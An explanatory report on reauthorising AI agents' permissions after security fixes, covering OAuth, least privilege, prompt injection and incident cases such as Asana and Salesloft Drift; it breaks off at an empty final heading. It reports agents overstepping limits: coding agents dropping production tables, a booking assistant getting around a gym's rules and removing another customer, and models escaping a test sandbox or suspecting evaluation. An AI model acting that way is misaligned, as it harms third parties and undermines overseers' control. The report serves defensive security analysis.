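# Reauthorising an AI agent's permissions after a security vulnerability is fixed

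## What gives an AI agent its permissions?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act on other systems, such as by reading email, changing a database or paying a refund. The model alone only produces text, and the effects of that text depend on the tools and accounts that people have connected to the model. When someone finds a security flaw in an agent, the organisation running it often cuts or reduces this access while engineers repair the fault. This repair, or remediation, is separate from reauthorisation, in which an authorised person decides which permissions the agent should have from then on. Whether remediation should lead to reauthorisation depends a good deal on where the access came from.

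Governments have begun to treat agents' access as a security matter. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA's announcement lists privilege escalation, which means gaining more access than anyone granted, among the new risks (CISA, 2026).

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for customer support. The support manager has approved the agent to read a shared inbox that receives 2,000 emails a day, read customer records, issue refunds of up to £200, and post to the company's internal chat. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this kind of decision a grant, which gives the agent part of someone's authority under stated conditions. Each specific action that the grant allows is a permission.

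### From text to action

The retailer's software gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the details each one needs. When a customer complains about a broken kettle, the model produces a structured request that names the refund tool and an amount. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this sequence that a model's choice of tool is only a proposal, so another part of the system has to decide whether to allow it.

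A connector carries the request to the outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents find and call tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

A service that receives an agent's request requires a credential, a secret or token that shows the request comes from a party it recognises. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes two ways an agent can get its authority. A user can delegate some of their own access, or an organisation can give the agent its own identity, much like a staff account.

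Verifying who sent a request doesn't establish what the sender is allowed to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access to certain information. In its airline example, a reservation clerk and a boarding clerk both have a genuine login, but only the boarding clerk may print the passenger list for a flight. Similarly, the retailer's payment system can verify that a request came from the support agent without determining whether the agent may refund £900.

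### One OAuth connection, step by step

Many online services handle delegation through OAuth 2.0, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012). Before OAuth, account owners typically gave the outside application their password. The application then had broad access to the account, and the owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it. OAuth instead gives the application a token, a string of characters that represents limited access for a limited time.

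Suppose the support manager connects the agent to the shared inbox.

1. The manager clicks "connect". The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the email provider's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, along with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a label for a kind of access, such as reading mail.
2. The manager signs in on the provider's page and consents. The agent's software never receives the password.
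3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a temporary code.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token and, if the provider chooses to issue one, a refresh token.
5. The software presents the access token whenever it asks for messages. The email service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the messages.
6. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. Nobody asks the manager again.

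Asana, which makes project-management software, documents how this works for agents. Its access tokens last one hour, and the agent uses a refresh token to get new ones without asking the user to consent again. Everything the agent does appears in Asana under the name of the user who authorised it. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that refresh tokens suit agents particularly well because an agent may keep working long after the person who started it has left the screen. The one-hour limit shortens the time a stolen access token is useful, but it does little to limit how long the agent keeps its access, which can continue until someone ends it or the refresh token reaches the provider's time limit.

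Several parties can end an application's access. The manager who consented to it can withdraw it without affecting other applications. The email provider can disable the application altogether or change the secret it uses to identify itself. Hardt recommends this after a compromise because it is much faster than cancelling refresh tokens one by one. The developer who registered the application can often do something similar. Asana, for example, lets developers reset the secret and choose which customers' workspaces may use the application. Revoking and replacing credentials after an incident takes more work than these steps alone.

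Some connections don't use a consent screen. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorisation optional. Under the specification, connectors that run as a local program beside the agent should get credentials from their environment, which in practice means whatever keys a developer has left there.

In the basic OAuth exchange, a token represents an application, a scope and a lifetime. It does not describe the model behind the application, the model's instructions, or the other tools connected to it. Even if an organisation replaces all of these as part of a security fix, the token will work exactly as before.

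### Permission on paper and effective authority

Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the task, the permitted recipients or the permitted content. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential genuine and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Each component works correctly, but the restriction is lost between the policy and the credential. Zhou and Zhang's test for a sound set-up is whether the approved policy permits every effect that the installed controls allow.

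An agent's permissions can greatly exceed what its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that uses one of GitHub's older access tokens to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

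Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, use the term "effective authority" for what an agent can cause with its combined tools, credentials, connectors and network reach, given the controls that work. It can exceed any single permission on paper, or fall short of a tool's advertised capabilities if a control reliably blocks an action. In a case from their field work, three developers had switched off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down, and the machines held credentials that could reach live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The company lost nothing because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but no control in place could have distinguished a scratch table from a vital one. Salomon and colleagues work for a company that sells security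 for coding agents, and they keep the underlying records confidential. The case shows how an agent's effective authority can come to exceed its permissions on paper, but it offers no evidence of how common this is.

The retailer's £200 limit raises the same difficulty. If the payment service offers only a general scope for refunds, the limit has to be set elsewhere. Putting it in the model's instructions is weak protection, because someone may get the model to ignore it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a signed record for each agent, which software checks before every tool call. Its sample record caps payments at $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. A daily cap would help the retailer, whose manager limited only the size of each refund. An agent that paid £200 on each of 2,000 emails in a day would give away £400,000 without exceeding that limit.

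### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, two of which appear in nearly all later work on agents. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and insisted that remembered results be updated whenever the underlying authority changes.

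Both are harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program does the same things each month, so an administrator can list what it needs. An agent chooses how to reach a goal, and different methods need different access. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that analyses approved records on the company's own machine with one that fetches a wider set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task itself does not. They propose that the agent first look for a plan that fits within its existing grant, and ask for more only if it finds none. Complete mediation is harder because a single tool call can set off effects in several services, and a check on that call may not cover all of them.

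### How an agent's reach grows

Even a careful grant of permissions reflects the agent only as it was when the grant was made. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which the original grant came to apply for longer, or more widely, than its conditions justified, even though the user had granted nothing further.

An agent's permissions grow most plainly through new tools. According to Asana's documentation, every authorisation covers all the tools available at the time and any that Asana adds later. The agent still cannot exceed the user's own rights in Asana, but a new tool can let it use more of them. A tool can also change while keeping its name. Zhou and Zhang give the example of one that begins forwarding data to an outside service. Surapani and colleagues would require a new approval, or a narrower scope,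 when a tool is added or its description changes. Scopes also tend to accumulate. When an agent needs another scope, the Model Context Protocol specification has the software request it together with all the scopes it requested before, so that earlier work does not break. The user may well see a consent screen for the addition, but the procedure has no step for dropping scopes the agent no longer needs.

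Memory has a similar effect when it includes past approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured this with harmless computing tasks and no attacker. It counted how many actions that would have needed a user's approval on a fresh installation ran without a request for approval once the agent had completed earlier tasks. In Goose, an open-source agent, all of them did after a single task. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the share was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. The results differ because one product applies a past approval more broadly than the other. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found that only 72 dealt with authority and that almost none offered a way to withdraw a permission or let it expire.

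When an agent delegates to other agents, together they can exceed what the user authorised even if each stays within its own limit. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, the agent passes the job to two helpers with permission to buy one each, and the user ends up with two. OAuth offers limited help here because, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes, its designers did not have chains of agents in mind. An agent can also gain influence over resources without formal delegation. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it, or can influence another agent that has access. An authorised call may also return something new, such as an account or a resource, that no one considered when granting the permission. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired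 by AI Agents* (2026) argues for a separate authorisation decision at that point.

An agent sometimes keeps a permission after its task no longer requires it. For example, an agent that needed to send one message may still be able to send more afterwards. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this privilege creep and tested it with a small model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail system. The researchers injected a leftover "send" action after the job no longer called for one. The action went through in all nine runs where permissions persisted, and in none of the three where each permission expired with its step. The agent completed its required actions in every run, so the expiry did not interfere with its work, though three runs in one simulated workflow are weak evidence for a general rule.

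*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of continuity, because after enough of these changes the agent that holds a live grant may no longer match the one the user evaluated.

The retailer's agent has changed in two of these ways since its launch. A colleague of the support manager added a file-sharing connector so that the agent could fetch product manuals, and the vendor introduced a memory that keeps notes between conversations. The colleague consented only to the file-sharing connection, and nobody reviewed the agent's four existing permissions again. If the connector can create public links, the agent can now expose the customer records it reads to strangers. Once stored in the memory, a sentence from one customer's email may affect how the agent treats another customer weeks later.

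Then a researcher discovers a flaw that lets some emails steer the agent. This is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a way to bypass authorisation, because the sender has no rights in the retailer's systems and uses the agent's instead. The services accept the agent's credentials because they are genuine. The retailer pauses the agent, and the vendor releases a fix. If the pause left the tokens in place, changing one setting will restore everything the agent could reach on the day of the discovery, including the file-sharing connector and whatever its memory has collected, even though the manager approved only four permissions.

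## What does fixing a flaw settle, and what does it leave open?

Remediation is the vendor's fix, which at best stops emails from steering the retailer's support agent. Restoration is the technical step of switching the agent's access back on, which an administrator at the retailer can do in seconds. Reauthorisation has to come from someone entitled to decide on the agent's permissions, such as the support manager. The vendor's release note covers only remediation, but it is easy to treat it as covering all three because they can happen on the same afternoon.

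Before the agent gets its access back, the retailer needs answers to four questions.

| Question | What would answer it at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Is the flaw gone? | The vendor's account of the fix, and tests of the repaired agent |
| Did anyone use the flaw, and did anything remain? | Refund, email and chat logs from before the pause, and a search of the agent's memory and shared links |
| Was the original grant justified? | The manager's reasons for the four permissions, compared with what support work needs |
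| Is that grant right for the agent as it is now? | A list of everything that has changed since the approval, including the new connector, the memory and the fix itself |

The fix is relevant only to whether the flaw is gone. The vendor can describe what its engineers changed, but it doesn't know why the manager let the agent pay refunds, or whether that was wise.

Public vulnerability records already list a flaw's fix separately from whether anyone has exploited it. A CVE is a numbered public record of a flaw in a product. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), which concerns Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives the version that fixed the flaw, and a separate entry from CISA reads "Exploitation: none". CISA's entry is a general assessment, so a company has to check its own logs to find out whether someone exploited the flaw on its developers' machines. If someone did, the effects may outlast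 the patch. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that a false memory planted in an agent can influence it weeks later.

### Permission and trust

An agent has permission to issue refunds if the payment service accepts its requests, whereas trust is a judgement about how the agent is likely to behave. An organisation can give access to an agent it doesn't trust and rely on controls to limit the damage, which is roughly Microsoft's position. Its head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that the most advanced models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin, because they are so easily swayed to get results regardless of an organisation's norms. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* reports that the warning came a couple of weeks after Microsoft unveiled infrastructure for containing agents in Windows.

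A patch can restore trust in the software, which is confidence that the program around the model works as its developers intended, for example that a confirmation prompt appears when it should. It does much less for trust in the operator (the people who run the agent) or in the model's conduct (how it uses its access in situations that no control governs).

Access to an AI model can depend on who the operator is, as it does with Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A security firm's access to Mythos therefore depends partly on what Anthropic knows about the firm, and fixing a software bug gives no reason to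 extend or withdraw that access.

Developers assess each model's conduct separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had rated an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it). The company then looked for new concerns in Opus 5 and reported none. A fix that replaces the model therefore also replaces part of the evidence used to approve the agent.

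### Coding errors in the product

Claude Code normally asks the user to confirm a command before running it, unless the command is on a list of those its developers consider safe. Before version 1.0.4, that list was too broad. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, someone who could get untrusted text in front of the model could use it to read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Users on the standard automatic update received the fix, and Anthropic later forced everyone off versions older than 1.0.24.

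The code editor Zed had a comparable fault in its agent panel. *CVE-2025-55012* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how an agent could bypass the editor's permission checks and run commands that should have needed the user's explicit approval. Version 0.197.3 fixed the fault. Until they updated, users could protect themselves by not using the panel or by limiting which files the agent could reach.

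In both products, the user had approved an agent that asks before it acts. The flaw gave the agent more authority in practice than the user had approved, and the patch restored the original limits without giving the agent a new purpose or new tools. A fix can settle a good deal for this kind of flaw, because engineers can identify the faulty code, correct it and name the first version without the flaw.

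Even so, a patch shows only that one route is closed. By May 2026 Zed had another advisory, listed in GCVE's *Zed* (2026), about a different way to bypass the list of allowed commands in the agent's terminal permissions. A user who took the 2025 patch as proof that Zed's permission checks were sound would have been wrong.

A patch can also leave a broader design weakness in place. *What the OpenClaw CVE Taught Me About My Own Attack Surface*, a post by moto-westai, describes an OpenClaw agent whose operator patched it within days of a vulnerability being disclosed. The patch closed the reported route, but the agent still carried out any request from an authenticated session, with no separate check on whether the request made sense. The post comes from a small company that is building its own control layer for agents, and it is written in the voice of the company's agent, so it is little more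 than an illustration.

### Permissions that were too broad

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that CISA announced in May, describes an invented but plausible case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and through it gains the ability to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity.

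Repairing the tool would shut out this attacker, but it would not reduce the access that made the attack so damaging. The next compromised tool would expose the same access. The flaw is that the agent was granted too much access, so restoring its old permissions would restore the flaw. Remediation and reauthorisation are therefore the same job, because someone has to decide which permissions procurement needs and remove the rest. A tester can then confirm that the agent's attempts to use the removed permissions fail.

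Excess access is hard to manage with the usual tools, since there is often no faulty product to patch. Salomon and colleagues, whose idea of effective authority appeared earlier, propose a type of record for it. They call the problem an "agentic posture vulnerability", where posture means the whole arrangement of model, tools, credentials, network reach and approval settings. A posture qualifies if it meets all four of these conditions:

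1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that people have approved or routinely expect.
3. The agent can reach a consequential effect.
4. The effect exceeds the agent's mandate, or lacks a check that ought to come before it, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace it properly.

The mandate is whatever the evidence shows people authorised the agent to do. That evidence includes instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions, and it may support a particular action, contradict it or leave unknown whether it was authorised. Salomon and colleagues would send unknown cases to a person for review rather than presume a violation.

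In the worked example, two coding agents each used a DROP TABLE command to delete scratch tables. The company did not class either deletion as a security incident, because the work was authorised and harmless. The case meets all four conditions, even though on an ordinary reading there was nothing to fix. The approvals would have stayed disabled and the credentials live until someone changed them, debugging was routine work, the agents could delete production data, and no check came before the deletion.

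The proposed lifecycle begins with confirming that the harmful effect is reachable. The security team then lists the affected agents and credentials and names an owner, who decides whether to remove the exposure, reduce it or accept it for a fixed period. If the owner decides to act, engineers make the change and someone verifies the result. For the database case, Salomon and colleagues suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a job needs it, and further authorisation before any command that alters a production database's structure.

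To close a record under their rule, the team needs evidence, for every affected agent, that the effect is now out of reach, narrower or behind a reliable check. An end to DROP TABLE commands isn't enough, because the same excess authority may next lead to a leaked credential or a changed server. If the team lacks the required evidence, someone has to accept the risk explicitly, with a named owner and a review date. Accepting the risk leaves the agent's access unchanged, so the rule is more lenient than it first appears. But a responsible person still has to decide that the agent may keep the permission, which is effectively reauthorisation.

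This is a security company's position paper, and it rests on one anonymised case. It leaves some hypotheses for others to test, including whether such records shorten exposures or prevent repeats. The paper also acknowledges that the definition depends on judgement, particularly about where an ordinary weak control ends and a posture vulnerability begins.

The method still identifies a problem at the retailer that the vendor's fix would leave in place. The file-sharing connector remains, support work is routine, a public link to customer records would be serious, and the manager never approved that combination. A team using this method would open a record for the connector and keep it open after the vendor fixed the email flaw.

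### Susceptibility to prompt injection

The retailer's own flaw is prompt injection, and most official and laboratory statements express doubt that anyone can eliminate it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the fullest argument. Published in December 2025, it compares prompt injection with an older web attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database always handles the text as data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, whether that came from its operator or from a stranger's email.

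David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. On this view, security teams should treat the remaining risk as permanent and be wary of any product whose seller claims to stop the attack. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

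Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'", though the company expects to keep reducing the risk. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had already said that one reason safe operations are hard to tell from malicious ones is that agents tightly mix instructions and data. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

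The best evidence against this pessimism came a month later with Claude Opus 5. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to Anthropic's figures. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

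These results are impressive, and anyone relying on the statements of December 2025 should take them into account, but they don't show that the risk has been eliminated. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, since (1 − 0.023)<sup>129</sup> is roughly 0.05. Real attackers also don't choose at random, and they keep whatever works. An attacker can send 15 emails to a retailer's support address for almost nothing, and at the Gray Swan rate, about one in 50 attacks would get through if each were tried 15 times.

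David C's argument is about what can be guaranteed, and Anthropic's figures measure how often attacks succeed, so both can be right. Tests of a fix for prompt injection can show how often a particular version resists particular attacks, but they can't show that the flaw is gone in the way that the faulty list in Claude Code is gone.

Reports of such fixes often confuse closing one route into an agent with correcting its underlying weakness. Zenity Labs, a security company, found that malicious content such as a calendar invitation could hijack the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity fixed the browser-side fault before Zenity published its findings, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you*, but Zenity's technology chief, Michael Bargury, still described the weakness as inherent in agentic systems. Bargury has a commercial interest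 in that view, but it is compatible with Perplexity having closed one route into the agent, because the agent's tendency to follow text it reads is a separate problem.

How a flaw is fixed also matters, because the fix often changes the agent. OpenAI's update to its Atlas browser agent strengthened the safeguards around the model and gave all users a newly trained model. Someone who had approved Atlas based on its earlier behaviour was now using a different model with the same access.

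Retraining a model on known attacks doesn't reliably protect it against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on successful attacks from a different automated tool. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. Attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks at its weakest, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The researchers think many of the extra attacks were the same trick in different words.

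Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them, but the pattern held in three of the four set-ups. A vendor's assurance that it trained an agent on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Retraining can also alter how well an agent does its job. Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to give up whenever their data looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. The researchers' own method avoided this, and their retrained model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% for the original. But the manager who approved the earlier version would not know about this improvement without new tests.

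If some risk will always remain, the retailer has to ask whether its original grant made sense. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the retailer isn't allowed to issue refunds, so under this rule an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either, at least without a check outside the model. The manager's grant would have been too broad from the first day, and training the model better would only make the retailer less likely to lose money because of it.

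### Unwanted behaviour without an attacker

An agent can take actions its user has not approved even when nobody has tricked it. In August 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre drew attention to an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant got the booking by making changes in the booking system that the user had not approved, which let it reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list, and GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that it could not undo the removal.

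An ordinary software fix may solve part of such a problem. If the gym's server enforced its own booking window, no assistant could get round it, and engineers could test that as they would any other rule. But the assistant would still be ready to look for a way round a limit, and might do so next in a system that doesn't enforce its limits. To change that, the developer has to retrain or replace the model.

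Anthropic's recent models show how much replacing a model can reduce a flaw. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), and most of the tasks could only be completed by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The fall is large, but 3.1% is still about 56 scenarios. The test made escape unusually easy and tempting, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday work.

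An improvement in one respect can come with a decline in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, but gave undesirable responses to harmful one-off requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An organisation that switched models to fix the sandbox problem would have needed to check for other problems.

Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns in its guidance that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

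Testing can show that a fix makes unwanted conduct less frequent under the conditions tested. If the fix is a new model, however, the earlier approval was based on the old model's conduct, so it is weak support for approving the new agent, even if the new agent is better.

### The case for restoring access automatically

There is a serious argument that none of this should hold up a working agent. Ordinary software keeps its permissions after a patch. If a phone app could use the camera before a security update, it still can afterwards, and nobody thinks the owner needs to decide again. On this view, the retailer suspended the agent's access without revoking the grant, so the manager's decision still stands and the administrator is only lifting the suspension. The business need hasn't changed either, since customers still write in about broken kettles.

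Delay also costs money. If staff need three minutes for each of the 2,000 daily emails, covering for the agent takes 100 hours a day, which costs £1,500 at £15 an hour. Frequent reviews can also harm security. If every update to Claude Code had suspended its permissions until the user approved them again, some users would have turned off automatic updates and stayed on the vulnerable version. Salomon and colleagues want more control over agents, but they also warn that badly placed approvals lead to fatigue and careless clicking.

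The comparison with ordinary software is sound when the patch is ordinary, as it was for the faults in Claude Code and Zed, where the repair restored a check that users had assumed was there all along. The comparison works poorly for the Atlas update, which gave a new model the existing access. A camera app would also deserve another review if an update changed how it decides when to take pictures.

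Nobody has withdrawn the suspended grant, but the manager's reasons for it may no longer apply. The manager approved an agent with four permissions and no memory, and the paused agent now has a file-sharing connector and several weeks of stored notes.

An unchanged business need is a reason to have the work done, but the retailer could meet that need with different permissions, such as letting the agent draft refunds for staff to approve. The retailer would also have had the same need even if the original permissions had been far too broad, as the procurement agent's were, so the need alone can't justify restoring them.

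A day's review is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of a loss by more than the cost of the day divided by the size of the loss. The retailer's agent could in theory pay out £400,000 in a day, so a £1,500 review is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a permission whose misuse could cost at most £5,000, the review would have to cut the risk by more than 30 percentage points, and waiting would usually be a waste. This is a reason to assess permissions separately and return access in stages.

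The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. This advice may give too little weight to the harm a retailer suffers when an email goes unanswered, since security agencies don't suffer it themselves. But they also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that pays refunds based on strangers' emails is already close to that limit.

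Automatic restoration is reasonable when the flaw was a coding error, the patch returns the agent to the behaviour that someone approved, and the model, tools, instructions and memory are otherwise the same. The organisation also needs good grounds to think that nobody exploited the flaw, and the original grant must have been narrow enough to justify. The organisation can settle much of this in advance by including formal rules in the grant that state which kinds of patch leave the permissions in force. Access can then return without another meeting because someone with the authority to decide has already approved it. The retailer's manager set no such rules, and it would have made little sense to approve in advance the return of access after a prompt injection fix to an agent that has since gained a connector and a memory.

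## How have organisations restored agents' access after an incident?

Organisations have restored access in very different ways after a flaw or incident. Asana made every customer reconnect manually. Salesforce restored access for most of one supplier's products, but not for the one whose credentials thieves had stolen. OpenAI restarted training without the live internet access its models had used before. Amazon repaired a fault without telling its customers. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which document dates and engineering changes well but seldom name the person who decided to restore access.

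### Asana's connector, June 2025

On 1 May 2025 Asana released a connector that let customers' AI agents work with their Asana projects. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another, and took the connector's server offline. The bug seems to have been there from the start, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quoted Asana's notice to customers. Nobody had attacked Asana, and there was no sign that anyone had looked at another organisation's data.

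Asana says its engineers fixed the code promptly, but the connector stayed offline for nearly two weeks. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies Asana's public status log, dates the outage from 5 to 17 June. On 16 June, Asana wrote to customers whose staff had used the connector. These customers could request logs of that use to check whether data had crossed between accounts, and Asana told them to delete any data that belonged to someone else.

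When the server came back the next day, Asana had reset all its connections, so each customer had to reconnect manually. The company told customers it wanted them to know about the problem and to have "full control" over when they reconnected.

Asana therefore decided when the service was fit to run, but left each customer to decide whether its own agents should use it. Agents had no access by default, so a customer with doubts didn't have to do anything. If Asana had kept the old connections active, that customer would have had to notice the email and disconnect in time.

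Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so customers had to take the repair largely on trust. The reset also didn't narrow any permissions. Whoever went through the usual consent screen gave the agent its usual access, even if someone else had originally approved it.

Asana later restricted the connector's tokens. Tokens for the second version work only with the connector, which limits what a thief could do with one. Developers must also register an application before it can connect. Asana describes the separate tokens as good security practice, so the change may have been unrelated to the bug.

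### Salesloft Drift, August and September 2025

Drift is an AI chat product that businesses use to talk to visitors on their websites. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, which can connect to a business's customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to access those records. They targeted hundreds of Salesforce customers' systems, and Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that several security companies, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, had confirmed that the campaign reached their systems.

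The attackers stole tokens rather than exploiting a fault in a model, so a chatbot that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped them. Salesloft still faced the retailer's problem on a much larger scale, because its product had lost access to other people's data and customers wanted the service back.

The dates come from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* (the company's page of security notices) and Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.

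- **March to June 2025:** Attackers entered the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens.
- **8 to 18 August:** The attackers used the tokens to copy data. Google's threat researchers thought the thefts might have continued beyond 18 August.
- **28 August:** Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift and, later that day, to every other Salesloft product.
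- **5 September:** Salesloft took Drift offline altogether.
- **7 September:** Salesforce restored the connection to Salesloft's other products but kept Drift disabled "until further notice".
- **16 September:** Salesloft brought Drift back online, starting with chat and reporting.
- **30 September:** Mandiant, a firm that Salesloft had hired to investigate, finished its work.

Salesforce initially disconnected far more than was known to be affected, including Salesloft's main platform. Salesloft had no evidence of malicious activity there and called the disconnection a precaution on Salesforce's part. Customers could still use the platform, but it stopped exchanging records with Salesforce. Salesloft's AI agents kept running on the last data copied from Salesforce, so for ten days an agent that summarised deals could have been using outdated records.

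By 7 September Salesforce had a reason to treat the products differently. Mandiant had verified that Drift's systems were technically separate from those of Salesloft's main platform, and searches of the main platform had found only limited reconnaissance by the attackers. When Salesforce announced its decision, it cited Salesloft's security measures and Mandiant's independent validation of them. Salesloft had hired Mandiant, so the validation was not wholly independent, but it gave Salesforce more evidence than Salesloft's word alone.

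Even then, the main platform returned gradually. Records on both sides had changed during the interruption, so Salesloft's staff contacted customers individually to reconcile them before turning synchronisation back on.

Salesloft brought Drift back with tighter controls. It replaced customers' tokens and its own passwords and other secrets, shortened sessions on its internal systems, and cut privileges to the lowest level each function needed. Salesloft could centrally invalidate the affected tokens of customers who had connected through OAuth. Some customers had instead connected Drift with API keys, long-lived secrets they managed themselves, so Salesloft had to ask them to revoke the keys in each outside service.

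Salesloft restored Drift's links to other companies' products one after another, and had not finished when it announced Drift's return. Mandiant finished its investigation two weeks later and found no sign of continuing compromise. The early return therefore did no visible harm, but customers who reconnected in mid-September did so without the final findings.

It is unclear when, or whether, Salesforce let Drift reconnect. Salesloft's later announcements give no date. Salesloft could repair Drift and put it back on customers' websites, but Salesforce controlled access to its own systems and did not have to restore it just because Drift was running again.

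Drift has also changed since it came back. Salesloft told customers that an outside company, Ada Chatbot, would handle data for its services, including Drift, from March 2026, and it added another, 1Mind, in May. A business that reconnected Drift in September 2025 had therefore assessed it before either company was added.

### OpenAI's long-running model, mid-2026

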